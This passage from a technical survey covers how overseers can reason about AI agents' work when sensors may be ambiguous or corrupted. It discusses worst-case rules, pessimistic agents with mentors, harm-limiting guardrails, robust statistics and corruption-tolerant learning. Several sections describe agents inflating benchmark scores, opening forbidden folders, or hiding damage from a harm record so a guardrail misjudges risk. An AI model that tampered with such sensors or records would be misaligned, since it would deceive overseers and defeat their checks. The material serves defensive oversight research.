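| −1 | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

An overseer deciding whether to accept the work benefits if its quality is high, so the worst case is a low estimate. A score of +1 then raises the estimate by 0.2 and a score of −1 lowers it by 0.8, even though the sensor's errors are equally likely to be high or low.

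The last column reverses this. Discarding the work is a mistake if its quality is high, so a high score is bad news for that action, and the overseer gives it nearly full weight. Someone who says "ambiguous sensors justify distrusting good news" is usually assuming, without saying so, that the decision is whether to accept the work. If the decision is instead whether to halt a live database conversion because an untried monitor has raised an alarm, the same rule implies that the overseer should be sceptical of the alarm.

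These worst-case figures therefore can't serve as beliefs. An overseer who considers both actions after a score of +1 would have to believe that the quality is both 0.2 and 0.8. If a colleague asks how good the work is, the accurate answer is "between 0.2 and 0.8".

### What Bayesians object to

Bayesians regard the two bets on the known urn as a mistake. Let *p* be the player's probability that the ambiguous urn has two other balls. The probability of a black coin ball after a black draw is then

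$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,p+\tfrac{4}{7}\,(1-p)$$

Preferring the known urn for black means that this is below 3/5, so *p* must be less than 3/10. Preferring it for white means that *p* must be more than 3/10. No value of *p* fits both preferences. Worse, if each bet pays a dollar, a player who values bets on the ambiguous urn at their worst case would sell the black one for 58 cents and the white one for 34 cents. Together the two bets pay a dollar whatever the colour, so the player would be selling a dollar for 92 cents.

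Defenders of the worst-case rule reply that the player has no value for *p*, and that the loss comes from judging the two bets separately. Under the rule, the two bets together are worth one dollar, so the player refuses the deal. An overseer who relies on one untested monitor for a hundred decisions should likewise apply the rule to the whole policy, because applying it to each decision separately can produce a policy that loses no matter what the monitor's error rates are.

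The second objection, about what happens over time, is harder to answer. Take a bet that pays a dollar if the coin ball in the ambiguous urn is black. Before the draw it is worth 50 cents, however many other balls there are. Its worst-case value is 57 cents after a black draw and 33 cents after a white one. Suppose a buyer offers 58 cents after a black draw and 35 cents after a white one. The player accepts either offer because it exceeds the worst-case value. Since black and white draws are equally likely, the player receives 46.5 cents on average for a bet that was worth 50. The player could have predicted this before the draw and would have preferred then to keep the bet, but sells it anyway.

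Epstein and Schneider avoid this change of mind by having people look ahead. In their model, a person works out what the bet will be worth after each possible reading and then takes the worst case over those future values. The bet is now worth about 45 cents before the draw, so selling for 46.5 looks acceptable both before and after it. But the bet would still be worth 50 cents to a person who could avoid seeing the draw, so that person would pay almost 5 cents not to look. An overseer who reasoned like this might pay to have a monitor switched off. Epstein and Schneider treat this aversion to looking as realistic for investors. In their model, the prospect of hard-to-interpret news lowers a share's price before the news arrives, whereas a Bayesian investor who isn't averse to risk would pay the same as before.

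A simpler remedy is for the overseer to decide beforehand what to do after each reading, and to stick to it. The overseer then compares whole plans, such as "accept after a pass, inspect after a failure", and can discard any plan that does worse than another under every possible error rate. Sticking to the plan takes some discipline, because after a bad reading the worst case will look worse than it did when the overseer made the plan.

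### Where does the range come from?

The worst-case rule depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the noise variance might lie between 0.1 and 9 instead of between 0.25 and 4, bad news counts nine times as much as good news instead of four times as much. If the developer can't rule out that tampering has made the new test suite pass 95% of bad changes, the rule gives a pass no weight. An anxious overseer can so justify almost any degree of distrust by imagining a worse sensor.

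Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's choices uniquely determine the set of probabilities if those choices satisfy the theorem's conditions. An economist can therefore infer the set from what someone does, but an overseer can't use the theorem to decide which set to adopt. Nehring (2016) argues more generally that theorems of this kind redescribe a pattern of behaviour in compact mathematical form, and that we can't formally infer the beliefs behind behaviour from the behaviour alone.

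The Bayesian answer also depends on a judgement. In the inspection example, the developer who thought rates of 10% and 60% equally likely accepted the change after a pass, but a developer who gives the 60% rate a probability above 75% should inspect. A developer with no basis for choosing between a probability of 50% and one of 80% has only moved the arbitrary choice from the range to the weights, but at least has a definite question to think about, which is whether the 60% rate is more than three times as likely as the 10% rate.

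*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper in the same tradition, suggests a way to limit the dispute. It calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. After a failed test, inspecting is better at every false-pass rate from 10% to 60%, so Bayesians and worst-case reasoners would both inspect. The overseer needs a rule for ambiguity only after a pass, when accepting is better if the false-pass rate is below 47.5% and inspecting is better if it is above.

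Sometimes the overseer can also narrow the range. Suppose the developer runs the new suite on 30 changes known to be bad, and six of them pass. The usual 95% interval for the rate of false passes is then about 8% to 39%. Accepting after a pass is now better across the whole interval, so the disagreement disappears. This works if the sensor stays the same and the agent can't influence it.

### Do people treat ambiguous news this way?

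Bao, Duffy and Zhu, in *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions and Asset Prices*, tested Epstein and Schneider's prediction on 353 students in Singapore. They first measured each student's attitude to ambiguity by offering bets on boxes with known and unknown mixtures of coloured balls. About two thirds were averse to ambiguity, meaning they would accept a known chance of winning below 50% rather than bet on the unknown box.

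The students then estimated the value of an asset over 20 rounds. The value had an average of 8 and a variance of 1, and each student received a private signal of it with added noise. In the first 15 rounds, they knew the variance of the noise. In the last five, they knew only that it lay between 0.25 and 4, the same range as in the example above. The researchers calculated how much weight each student gave the signal. Some students only made forecasts. The others also traded in groups of six, either in a *call market*, where everyone trades at one price (here the median of the six forecasts), or in a *double auction*, where people post offers to buy and sell. The table gives the average weights for the students who were averse to ambiguity.

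| Setting | Weight on good news | Weight on bad news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts only | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Call market | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Double auction | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The forecasters gave bad news more weight than good news, as the theory predicts, but the gap was far smaller than it would be for a person who fully assumes the worst, who would give good news a weight of 0.2 and bad news 0.8. The computer drew the noise variance evenly from the range, and the appropriate weight for such draws averages about 0.37. So this group treated good news roughly as a well-informed Bayesian would and overreacted to bad news. However, only 27 people in the forecasting group were averse to ambiguity, and the difference in weights was not statistically significant for the forecasting group as a whole.

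The asymmetry vanished in the call market and reversed in the double auction. Bao and colleagues explain the reversal by the presence of sellers, for whom a high value is bad news. People who mostly posted offers to buy gave good signals a weight of 0.11 and bad ones 0.64, while those who mostly posted offers to sell gave them 0.57 and 0.15. We would expect this pattern if "good" and "bad" depend on the action, but ordinary haggling would also produce it, since buyers name low prices and sellers name high ones whatever they believe. When the researchers asked both sides how noisy they thought the signal was, neither side's answers differed clearly between good and bad news. The forecasting results are therefore better evidence for the theory than the auction results.

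### An agent that assumes the worst

An AI agent can apply the worst-case rule to its own actions. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) present an idealised agent that does this and prove that it avoids causing new kinds of disaster, even ones its designers couldn't describe.

The agent considers many *world-models*, each of which is a hypothesis that predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. It updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, and chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest:

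$$\text{chosen policy}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in M_\beta}V_\nu^{\pi}$$

*V* is the expected future reward of policy π if model ν is true. With β at 0.95, the agent ignores the least probable 5% of its beliefs and assumes the worst about the rest. This partly answers the complaint about arbitrary ranges, because the set of models now comes from the evidence and a single adjustable number.

An agent that always assumes the worst would never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent defers to the mentor if its own worst-case value is zero, and may also defer when a sample from its beliefs suggests the mentor would earn much more reward. Over time, the agent's own policy comes to earn at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

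The safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened. Let μ be the true world, and imagine a second world that is identical until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as *E* hasn't happened, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the second world less probable relative to the first. This is the same fact that defeated the household robot, whose readings fitted two opposite worlds equally well. Here it works in the designers' favour. If β is high enough, the second world always stays in the agent's set, so every action that would cause *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks something else or calls the mentor. Over the agent's whole lifetime,

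$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause }E)\le\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where *w*(μ) is the probability the agent first gave to the true world and *c* is the probability of the second world relative to the true one. Suppose these are 0.01 and 0.001. To keep the risk below 1%, β must be 0.9999999. At a β of 0.95 the formula gives an upper limit of 5,000, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, so that the true world has already gained probability by the time the agent takes over.

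If neither the robot nor its mentor had ever stood in the shower, a sufficiently pessimistic version of the robot would stay out even if it didn't know that water damages the sensor, because in some possible world showering ends all reward. But the guarantee has demanding assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's hypotheses, and a program must be able to recognise *E* within the same limits on time and memory that define those hypotheses. True rewards must always stay above zero. The mentor must not cause the disaster, since the guarantee doesn't cover an event that has already happened. The agent is also impossible to run except with a very simple set of models.

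The agent does more than copy its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns only 1/2. At any level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

A follow-up paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), gets similar caution without a worst case over several models. It uses an ordinary Bayesian agent with one overall belief. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also thinks that a reward as low as −*L* is possible. Once it has learned to expect rewards near the top of the scale, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 999, a 0.2% probability that all future rewards will be −999 is enough to trigger this. The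 agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn from better strategies.

This result supports the Bayesian side of the argument, because suspicion of the unfamiliar can come from a single belief that leaves room for surprises and a very large penalty for the worst of them, without a special rule for ambiguity. The previous section discussed this kind of unequal penalty. Choosing *L* replaces choosing a range, and it matters just as much. For the agent never to cause an event before a mentor does, *L* has to double with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, so complicated disasters need enormous penalties.

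Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and they give a rate, which the 2020 paper could not. Their agent is still impossible to compute exactly, and they haven't tested an approximation. It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it can't reach results beyond what its mentors could achieve. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and the mentor would then take over the wrong system.

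*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) measures unfamiliarity more simply, by the distance between the present situation and those the agent has already seen. The agent asks its mentor for help when that distance is large. Under standard assumptions, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time, even when some mistakes can't be undone. But the overseer has to supply a measure of distance that reflects danger, and a situation involving the live database can look almost the same as one involving a copy.

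### Limiting the probability of harm

A second line of work keeps the agent as it is and adds a *guardrail*, a separate check that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to a committee of advisers whose theories all fit the evidence. One adviser is right, but nobody knows which, and in a vote the right one may be outvoted. The committee can't underestimate the danger if it follows the adviser who predicts the most harm, but it may exaggerate the danger badly.

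The paper proposes using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Theories are ranked by their probability given the data. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The following example uses an α of 0.05.

| Theory | Probability | Share of the total so far | On the committee? | Predicted risk of harm |
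| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 100% | yes | 1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | yes | 2% |
| C | 8% | 8% | yes | 20% |
| D | 2% | 2% | no | 90% |

The probability-weighted average risk is 4.6%. The cautious estimate is 20%, from theory C. A guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 10% would allow this action if it used the average and block it if it used the cautious estimate.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate is an upper limit on the true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all actions at all times:

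$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{i\in I_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory }i)$$

*I* is the committee, and the result holds if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability. If that probability was 1 in 1,000 and the overseer wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.00005. The result would therefore not be guaranteed for the committee in the table, whose α is 0.05. With an α of 0.00005, the committee would include theory D, and the estimate would be 90%.

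The overseer can use a simpler version when the observations are independent and all come from the same source. It picks the theory with the highest probability multiplied by predicted harm. With enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk. The assumption fails if an agent changes its behaviour as it learns, because its new actions produce a different kind of data.

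The researchers tested these guardrails in a game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown payoffs. A payoff that is too high causes an explosion, which ends the round. They designed the game to resemble cases where what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The agent starts with 1,024 equally probable theories about the payoffs and plays up to 25 turns. Over 10,000 rounds, the researchers compared the cautious guardrails with one that used the average risk and one that was given the true theory.

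With α near 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. It blocked very little when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that worst-case reasoning beats averaging with a strict threshold. The threshold mattered a great deal. Even the cheating guardrail often let the game explode when it allowed each action a 10% risk, because a 10% risk on every turn adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 turns.

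The researchers also checked how often the cautious estimate was higher than the true risk. At larger values of α, it was too high considerably more often than the theory requires, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimates at those settings were usually too low. An overseer who judged the guardrail by its overall rate of overestimates would think it cautious, although it usually underestimated the risk of the actions that mattered most.

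All of this relies on a record of past harm, which is also a sensor. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when the system *records* harm as having occurred. While the recording works, both predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can separate them. Suppose they start out equally probable, and then the agent does some damage and keeps it out of the record. If a record showing no harm had a 1% chance under the first theory and a 100% chance under the second, the odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of the second, even though the first was right about the harm.

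Before the first such failure, a small enough α will very probably keep both theories on the committee. If the first theory counts tampering with the record as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. That protection may be gone after a successful attempt, so an overseer can't count on learning from experience and has to treat tampering as harmful from the outset.

Later proposals from overlapping groups of researchers rely more on averaging. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Used as a guardrail, it would average the probability of harm over all plausible explanations of the data. It could still reject an action that is dangerous under only some explanations, if those are plausible enough. It must not pick one explanation and ignore an equally good one that predicts harm.

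*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a formal argument. Its guardrail withholds an answer if the log-odds of harm are higher by more than a set threshold when the answer is released than when it is withheld. This comparison accounts for the fact that doing nothing can also be dangerous. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that lets serious harm through by systematically understating it. The guarantee is relative to what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from the same data. If the data contain too little about some hazard, the ideal Bayesian may underestimate it too, and the guardrail will release the answer.

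## What robust statistics can and cannot correct

An overseer who cannot quantify a sensor's error rates may still be confident that most of its readings are sound. *Robust statistics*, the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong, starts from that assumption. Its methods limit the effect of a few wildly false readings, but they don't justify discounting good news more than bad news unless the overseer also knows which way the false readings err.

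### A share of readings from an arbitrary source

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model in 1964. Most readings come from the process that the sensor should measure, but a share ε comes from some other source:

$$F=(1-\varepsilon)F_0+\varepsilon H$$

Here *F*₀ is the distribution of valid readings, *H* is the distribution of false ones, and *F* is the mixture the overseer sees. Mixing false readings with valid ones is called *contamination*. *H* can be any distribution, so the false readings could be random noise, a stuck value or numbers an agent made up.

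Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a web service, then measures the new version's requests per second ten times. Sound measurements would give 52, 54, 56, 58, 59, 61, 62, 64, 66 and 68. But in some runs the service returns stored answers instead of computing them, and the benchmark records 1,000. In the table below, the first such fault replaces the 58 and the second replaces the 54. In the last row, a crash replaces the 62 with a 0. With ten readings, the *median* is halfway between the two middle ones. The *trimmed mean* here leaves out the highest and lowest readings and averages the other eight.

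| Readings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sound | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One inflated to 1,000 | 154 | 61.25 | 61.5 |
| Two inflated to 1,000 | 249 | 179.5 | 63 |
| One lowered to 0 | 53.8 | 58.75 | 58.5 |

An estimate's *breakdown point* is the largest share of readings that can be false without making its error arbitrarily large. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) gives this share as zero for the mean, 10% for a mean that trims 10% of readings from each end, and one half for the median of a large sample. With ten readings, one false reading can make the mean's error arbitrarily large and two can do the same to the trimmed mean, while the median withstands four.

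The median also has *bounded influence*, meaning a single reading can move it only a limited amount, however extreme that reading is. If the first fault had recorded 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the mean would have risen to about 100,000, but the median would still have been 61.5.

A developer with a pass mark needs a finer measure, because an estimate can be wrong enough to change the decision long before it breaks down. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) measure how few readings someone would have to alter to move an estimate by a set amount or reverse the result of a statistical test. Suppose the developer sees the ten readings in the first row, doesn't know that they are sound, and requires a median of at least 58. If two of the higher readings were inflated and belonged at the bottom, the median would be 57, so accepting the work is safe only if at most one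 reading is false. With a requirement of 55, it would take four false readings to change the decision. Ke and Avella Medina's measure considers shifts in both directions and uses the one that needs fewer alterations, but a developer who fears only inflation can consider just the alterations that lower the median.

### High and low errors get the same treatment

In the table, a false 0 lowers the median exactly as much as a false 1,000 raises it, and the same is true of the trimmed mean. Huber's estimate is also symmetrical. It counts readings near the centre in full and limits the influence of those beyond a set distance on either side. For normally distributed readings with 10% contamination, the best distance is 1.14 standard deviations. But the proof that this is best assumes that the contamination is symmetrical, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether high and low readings deserve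 equal trust.

If all the false readings lie on one side, even the median is off. Suppose the sound readings have a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the false ones all lie far above them. Half of all readings lie below the observed median *b*, and all of these are sound. Therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(b)=\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

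where Φ(*b*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *b*. At an ε of 10%, the median is 0.14 standard deviations too high. More data doesn't help if the share of false readings stays the same, which is why *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes Huber's model as quite pessimistic.

*Short course on robust statistics* proves that no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error, provided that adding an amount to every reading shifts that estimate by the same amount. The proof uses a mirror image, much as the household robot example did, to construct a pattern of readings that fits two explanations equally well. Either the true centre is 0.14 below the middle and false readings have filled out the upper side, or it is 0.14 above the middle and they have filled out the lower side. The answer "the middle" is wrong by 0.14 in both cases, and any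 other answer is further off in one of them. An overseer who knows that false readings are always inflated can rule out the second explanation and lower the estimate by 0.14.

### How far down an overseer can go

That correction depends on knowing that sound readings follow a normal distribution. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) derives limits that hold for any distribution. Suppose that up to 10 of 100 readings may be false and that faults strike at random. If ten are false, half of the 90 sound readings, or 45, lie below the true median. The true median is then between the 45th percentile of the observed readings, if all ten false readings lie above it, and the 55th, if all ten lie below it.

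Now suppose that faults can only inflate readings. Without the faults, about five of the ten affected readings would have been below the true median. Inflation can lift those five above it but can't push the other five below it, so between 45 and 50 of the observed readings lie below the true median. The true median must therefore lie between the 45th and 50th percentiles of the observed readings, which is the lower half of the range possible when the direction of error is unknown.

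An agent that tampers with a sensor gains most by altering results that would have been bad, so it doesn't choose readings at random. It could raise ten readings from below the true median to above it, leaving only 40 below. Horowitz and Manski call this *corrupted* sampling, and it widens the range to between the 40th and 60th percentiles, or between the 40th and 50th if errors can only inflate readings. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) makes a similar distinction between an adversary who sees the data before choosing what to alter and one who must choose before seeing it.

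The table shows these limits for a large set of observed scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Up to 10% of the scores may be false.

| Possible errors | True median if faults strike at random | True median if the agent picks which scores to alter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In either direction | 68.7 to 71.3 | 67.5 to 72.5 |
| Only inflation | 68.7 to 70 | 67.5 to 70 |

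An overseer who does not know whether the agent would raise or lower scores has no reason to move the median away from 70. If the agent can only inflate scores, 70 is the highest median that fits the evidence, and an overseer who wants to limit the largest possible error should choose the middle of the range, about 68.7. But 10% contamination never justifies marking the median down by more than 2.5 points. An overseer who marks it down to 60 is assuming that the agent altered at least 34% of the scores, and should be ready to defend that figure.

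Pass rates have similar limits. If 80% of an agent's runs pass and the agent could have changed up to 10% of all runs from failures to passes, the true rate is between 70% and 80%. Suppose instead that all of a very large number of runs pass. If faults occur at random, the unaffected runs are a representative sample, and all of them passed, so the true rate is also 100%. If the agent chose which results to alter, the true rate could be as low as 90%.

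The overseer can't learn ε from the readings and has to get it from another source. Horowitz and Manski argue that every robust method depends on an assumed limit on the share of errors, even if its users never state one. They cite a textbook's rule of thumb that gross errors make up 1% to 10% of routine data. There is no comparable figure for AI agents. In the experiment with planted solutions, agents opened the forbidden folder in anywhere from zero to about 60% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt.

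An overseer who knows both the direction of error and how uncorrupted readings are distributed can do better than these limits. Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection*, use the example of pollution sensors spread across a city. Local sources can raise a sensor's reading above the background level but not lower it, so low readings are more informative about the background. Their method takes a low percentile and adds its known distance from the centre. If uncorrupted readings are normally distributed, this means adding 1.28 standard deviations to the observed 10th percentile. When 10% of the readings are greatly inflated, this estimate is 0.06 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.14 for the median. Using the 1st percentile reduces the error to 0.04.

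Low percentiles are noisy in small samples, but the overseer can use lower ones as readings accumulate. Carpentier and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. The method works even if more than half of the readings are inflated, but it relies almost entirely on bad news. If crashes produce false zeros in more than 10% of runs, the 10th percentile is a false zero, and the estimate is worse than the median.

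### Where the protection ends

The median's worst-case error grows slowly at first, then faster as the share of false readings nears half. It is 0.14 standard deviations when 10% of readings are false, 0.32 at 20%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.1 at 49%. At 50%, false readings can put the median anywhere.

Well below that point, an agent can still do damage with false readings that look plausible. If the two faulty benchmark runs had recorded 70 instead of 1,000, the median would still have been 63. The trimmed mean would have been 63.25 and the ordinary mean 62.8. All three are about 3 requests per second too high, and none of the ten numbers looks odd. That small gain is enough for the agent to pass if the pass mark is 62.

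A common rule that discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean would keep even the two readings of 1,000, an effect statisticians call *masking*. The two readings together raise the mean to 249 and the standard deviation to about 376, so each is only two standard deviations above the mean.

The median also fails if one fault affects every reading. If the benchmark's clock runs slow and adds 20 to all ten results, the median rises from 60 to 80 and the spread stays the same. Taking more readings with the same clock doesn't help, just as adding sensors that share a fault doesn't make a vote safer.

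Robust methods can also discard bad news that is true. If an agent's change works in 99 runs out of 100 and deletes the user's data in the other, the median run looks fine, and a trimmed mean drops the data loss as if it were a sensor fault. An overseer should investigate an outlier like this before excluding it with a robust average.

### Learning from corrupted rewards

Agents that learn from rewards also have difficulty telling rare events from faults. Q-learning, the method that got stuck on the corrupt tile in the earlier grid experiment, keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. It adjusts the table after every step using the latest reward, so a single enormous false reward can badly distort its estimates.

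Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, assume that each reward has a probability ε, below one half, of being replaced by an arbitrary value. An adversary chooses the false value but not when it appears. Their method stores the rewards for each action in each state and uses a trimmed mean of them instead of the latest reward. It also ignores any average that falls outside a plausible range. After *T* steps, the largest error in the table is, apart from slowly growing factors, at most about

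$$\frac{A}{\sqrt T}+\frac{B\,\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}$$

where σ measures the ordinary noise in the rewards, and *A* and *B* don't depend on the amount of corruption. Each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before. The first term shrinks as the agent gathers data, but the second doesn't. Cutting the share of false rewards to a quarter only halves it. If γ is 0.99, the division by 1 − γ multiplies it by 100, because a small error in each reward adds up over a long future.

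Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid an error of this kind, again by constructing two worlds that produce the same data. A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an action's recorded reward is 0 in 99% of trials and 10 in the other 1%. The action is worth 0 if the tens are false, but 0.1 on average if they are real, and 0.1 is the square root of 1%. An agent that allows for 1% corruption can't tell which is true, however many trials it runs. The same applies to rare readings of −10. The problem disappears when rewards have no ordinary noise, because all sound readings for an action are then identical and the median reading is exactly right.

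The method needs an upper limit on ε, and the guarantee weakens if the developer sets that limit too high. The guarantee also covers only corruption that occurs at random moments, not corruption tied to a place or an action, like the household robot's faulty reading in the shower.

In the first paper, false rewards do more harm in situations that the agent rarely visits. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, remove this weakness by collecting a large batch of data before each update. Their method also tolerates false observations of which state the agent has reached. These false observations add an error proportional to ε rather than to its square root, because the agent knows the range in which the values it averages must lie. The proof requires ε to be below about 8%. In simulations with up to 20% corruption, the method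 stayed near the correct values while ordinary Q-learning did not. The false rewards in the main tests were −1,000,000, so these tests covered fake *bad* news that is far easier to spot than a slightly altered score.

Human feedback can be corrupt as well. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that makes *K* attempts at a task. After each one, a person says whether it was better than a fixed reference attempt. An adversary sees the answer and may reverse it, up to *C* times in all. The aim is to do well in the worst share α of outcomes, for instance the worst 20%. The total shortfall compared with the best policy grows no faster than

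$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

apart from slowly growing factors. Here *d* is the number of features that describe an attempt, and κ reflects how clearly people's answers reveal their preferences. If the number of reversed answers is fixed, the average shortfall per attempt falls towards zero as attempts accumulate. If the adversary keeps reversing 1% of answers, *C* grows along with *K*, and the guaranteed average stops improving. Concentrating on the worst 20% of outcomes makes the penalty for reversed answers five times as large as it would be for average performance.

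Ni and Lai's method gives less weight to comparisons that involve unfamiliar kinds of attempts, where one reversed answer could do the most harm. It fixes the weight before the answer arrives, so a favourable answer counts as much as an unfavourable one would have. In a small simulated task with 6,000 attempts and 20 reversed answers, its total shortfall was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that also allowed for corruption but weighted all answers equally.

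A third version, which assumed that every answer was honest, sometimes had a smaller shortfall than either of the other two, but its estimates of its own uncertainty were wrong. With 80 answers reversed, or 1.3% of the total, the true reward fell outside its estimated range at some point in each of the ten trials.

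## Pessimism when learning from fixed data and learned rewards

A learning system can choose badly even if every reading is uncorrupted, because it may have a thousand readings for one option and only four for another. The usual protection is *pessimism*, which means judging each option by a low but plausible estimate of its value instead of the best single estimate. Good news then counts for less when few readings support it. The theory behind pessimism is strong, but it assumes uncorrupted data. Recent work also disputes how much pessimism a learner needs.

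### The best-looking option is often the least tested

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a system on a record of past decisions and their results, without letting it try anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials and online education as possible uses. Nobody can simulate patients or students accurately, and a system that experiments on real ones may harm them. A developer could likewise train a coding agent on the logs of earlier agents before giving it access to a live system.

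A record covers only what past decision-makers did. Suppose they chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the developer wants to know how well one particular sequence of actions would do. Only about one run in a million follows that sequence. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Many methods avoid it by estimating the value of each action in each situation and combining the estimates. This helps because different runs often pass through the same situations. Even then, the record has to include the situations a good policy would reach and the actions it would take in them.

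Suppose the logs contain two ways of repairing a faulty program. Earlier agents patched the existing code 1,000 times and rewrote the whole module four times, and each attempt has a score between 0 and 1. With 95% probability, the true average of an option lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the average observed in *n* independent trials. Subtracting this margin gives a *lower confidence bound*.

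| Option | Trials | Average score | Margin | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch the code | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Rewrite the module | 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

A learner that chooses by average will rewrite modules, while a pessimistic one will patch. If rewriting kept its average of 0.90, it would need 32 trials before its lower bound exceeded patching's.

When many options have each been tried only a few times, at least one will often have a high average by chance. Suppose 50 methods are all worth 0.50, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If each method is tried four times, its average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there is a 68% chance that at least one of the 50 averages more than 0.70. This is the optimizer's curse again, made worse because the least tested options have the noisiest averages.

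The lower bound is used to choose between methods, not to estimate their value. Someone who initially expected 0.50 from any method, and gave that expectation as much weight as four trials, would now estimate both patching and rewriting at about 0.70 and have no preference between them.

### Why overrating does more harm than underrating

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove that high and low errors affect a choice differently, even if they are equally common. Let *f*(*x*) be the true value of option *x* and *f̂*(*x*) its estimated value. If *x*\* is the best option and *x̂* is the one with the highest estimate, then

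$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\ \le\ \min_x\Big(\big[f(x^*)-f(x)\big]+\big[f(x)-\hat f(x)\big]\Big)+\max_x\big[\hat f(x)-f(x)\big]$$

The first term on the right is small if the estimates don't underrate at least one of the good options by much, but the last term is small only if they don't overrate *any* option by much. Suppose ten options are each worth 0.7 and the estimates underrate nine of them by 0.3. The learner picks the tenth and loses nothing. But if the estimates are right about all ten and overrate an eleventh option, worth 0.2, by 0.6, the learner picks the eleventh and loses 0.5.

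This asymmetry depends on having many options. An overseer choosing only between one change and the old version can lose as much by underrating the change as by overrating it. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have many dangerous options, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them.

Their algorithms have a setting, α, that runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism). The guarantee they prove never gets worse as α rises, yet they write that the best value is generally somewhere in between. Both can be true because the guarantee describes the worst case, and full pessimism reduces performance somewhat in ordinary cases.

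They also distinguish two kinds of pessimistic learner. One measures its uncertainty and lowers its value estimates more for options it knows less about. The other stays close to what past decision-makers did. If the record mixes a few expert runs with many random ones, the second learner copies a lot of random behaviour, while the first can still follow the experts. The second may also never find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

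### Pessimistic value iteration

The best-known theoretical result on learning with an uncertainty penalty comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Their method, *pessimistic value iteration*, starts at the last step of the task and works backwards. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, it calculates

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\text{estimated reward}+\text{estimated value of the next situation}-\Gamma(s,a)$$

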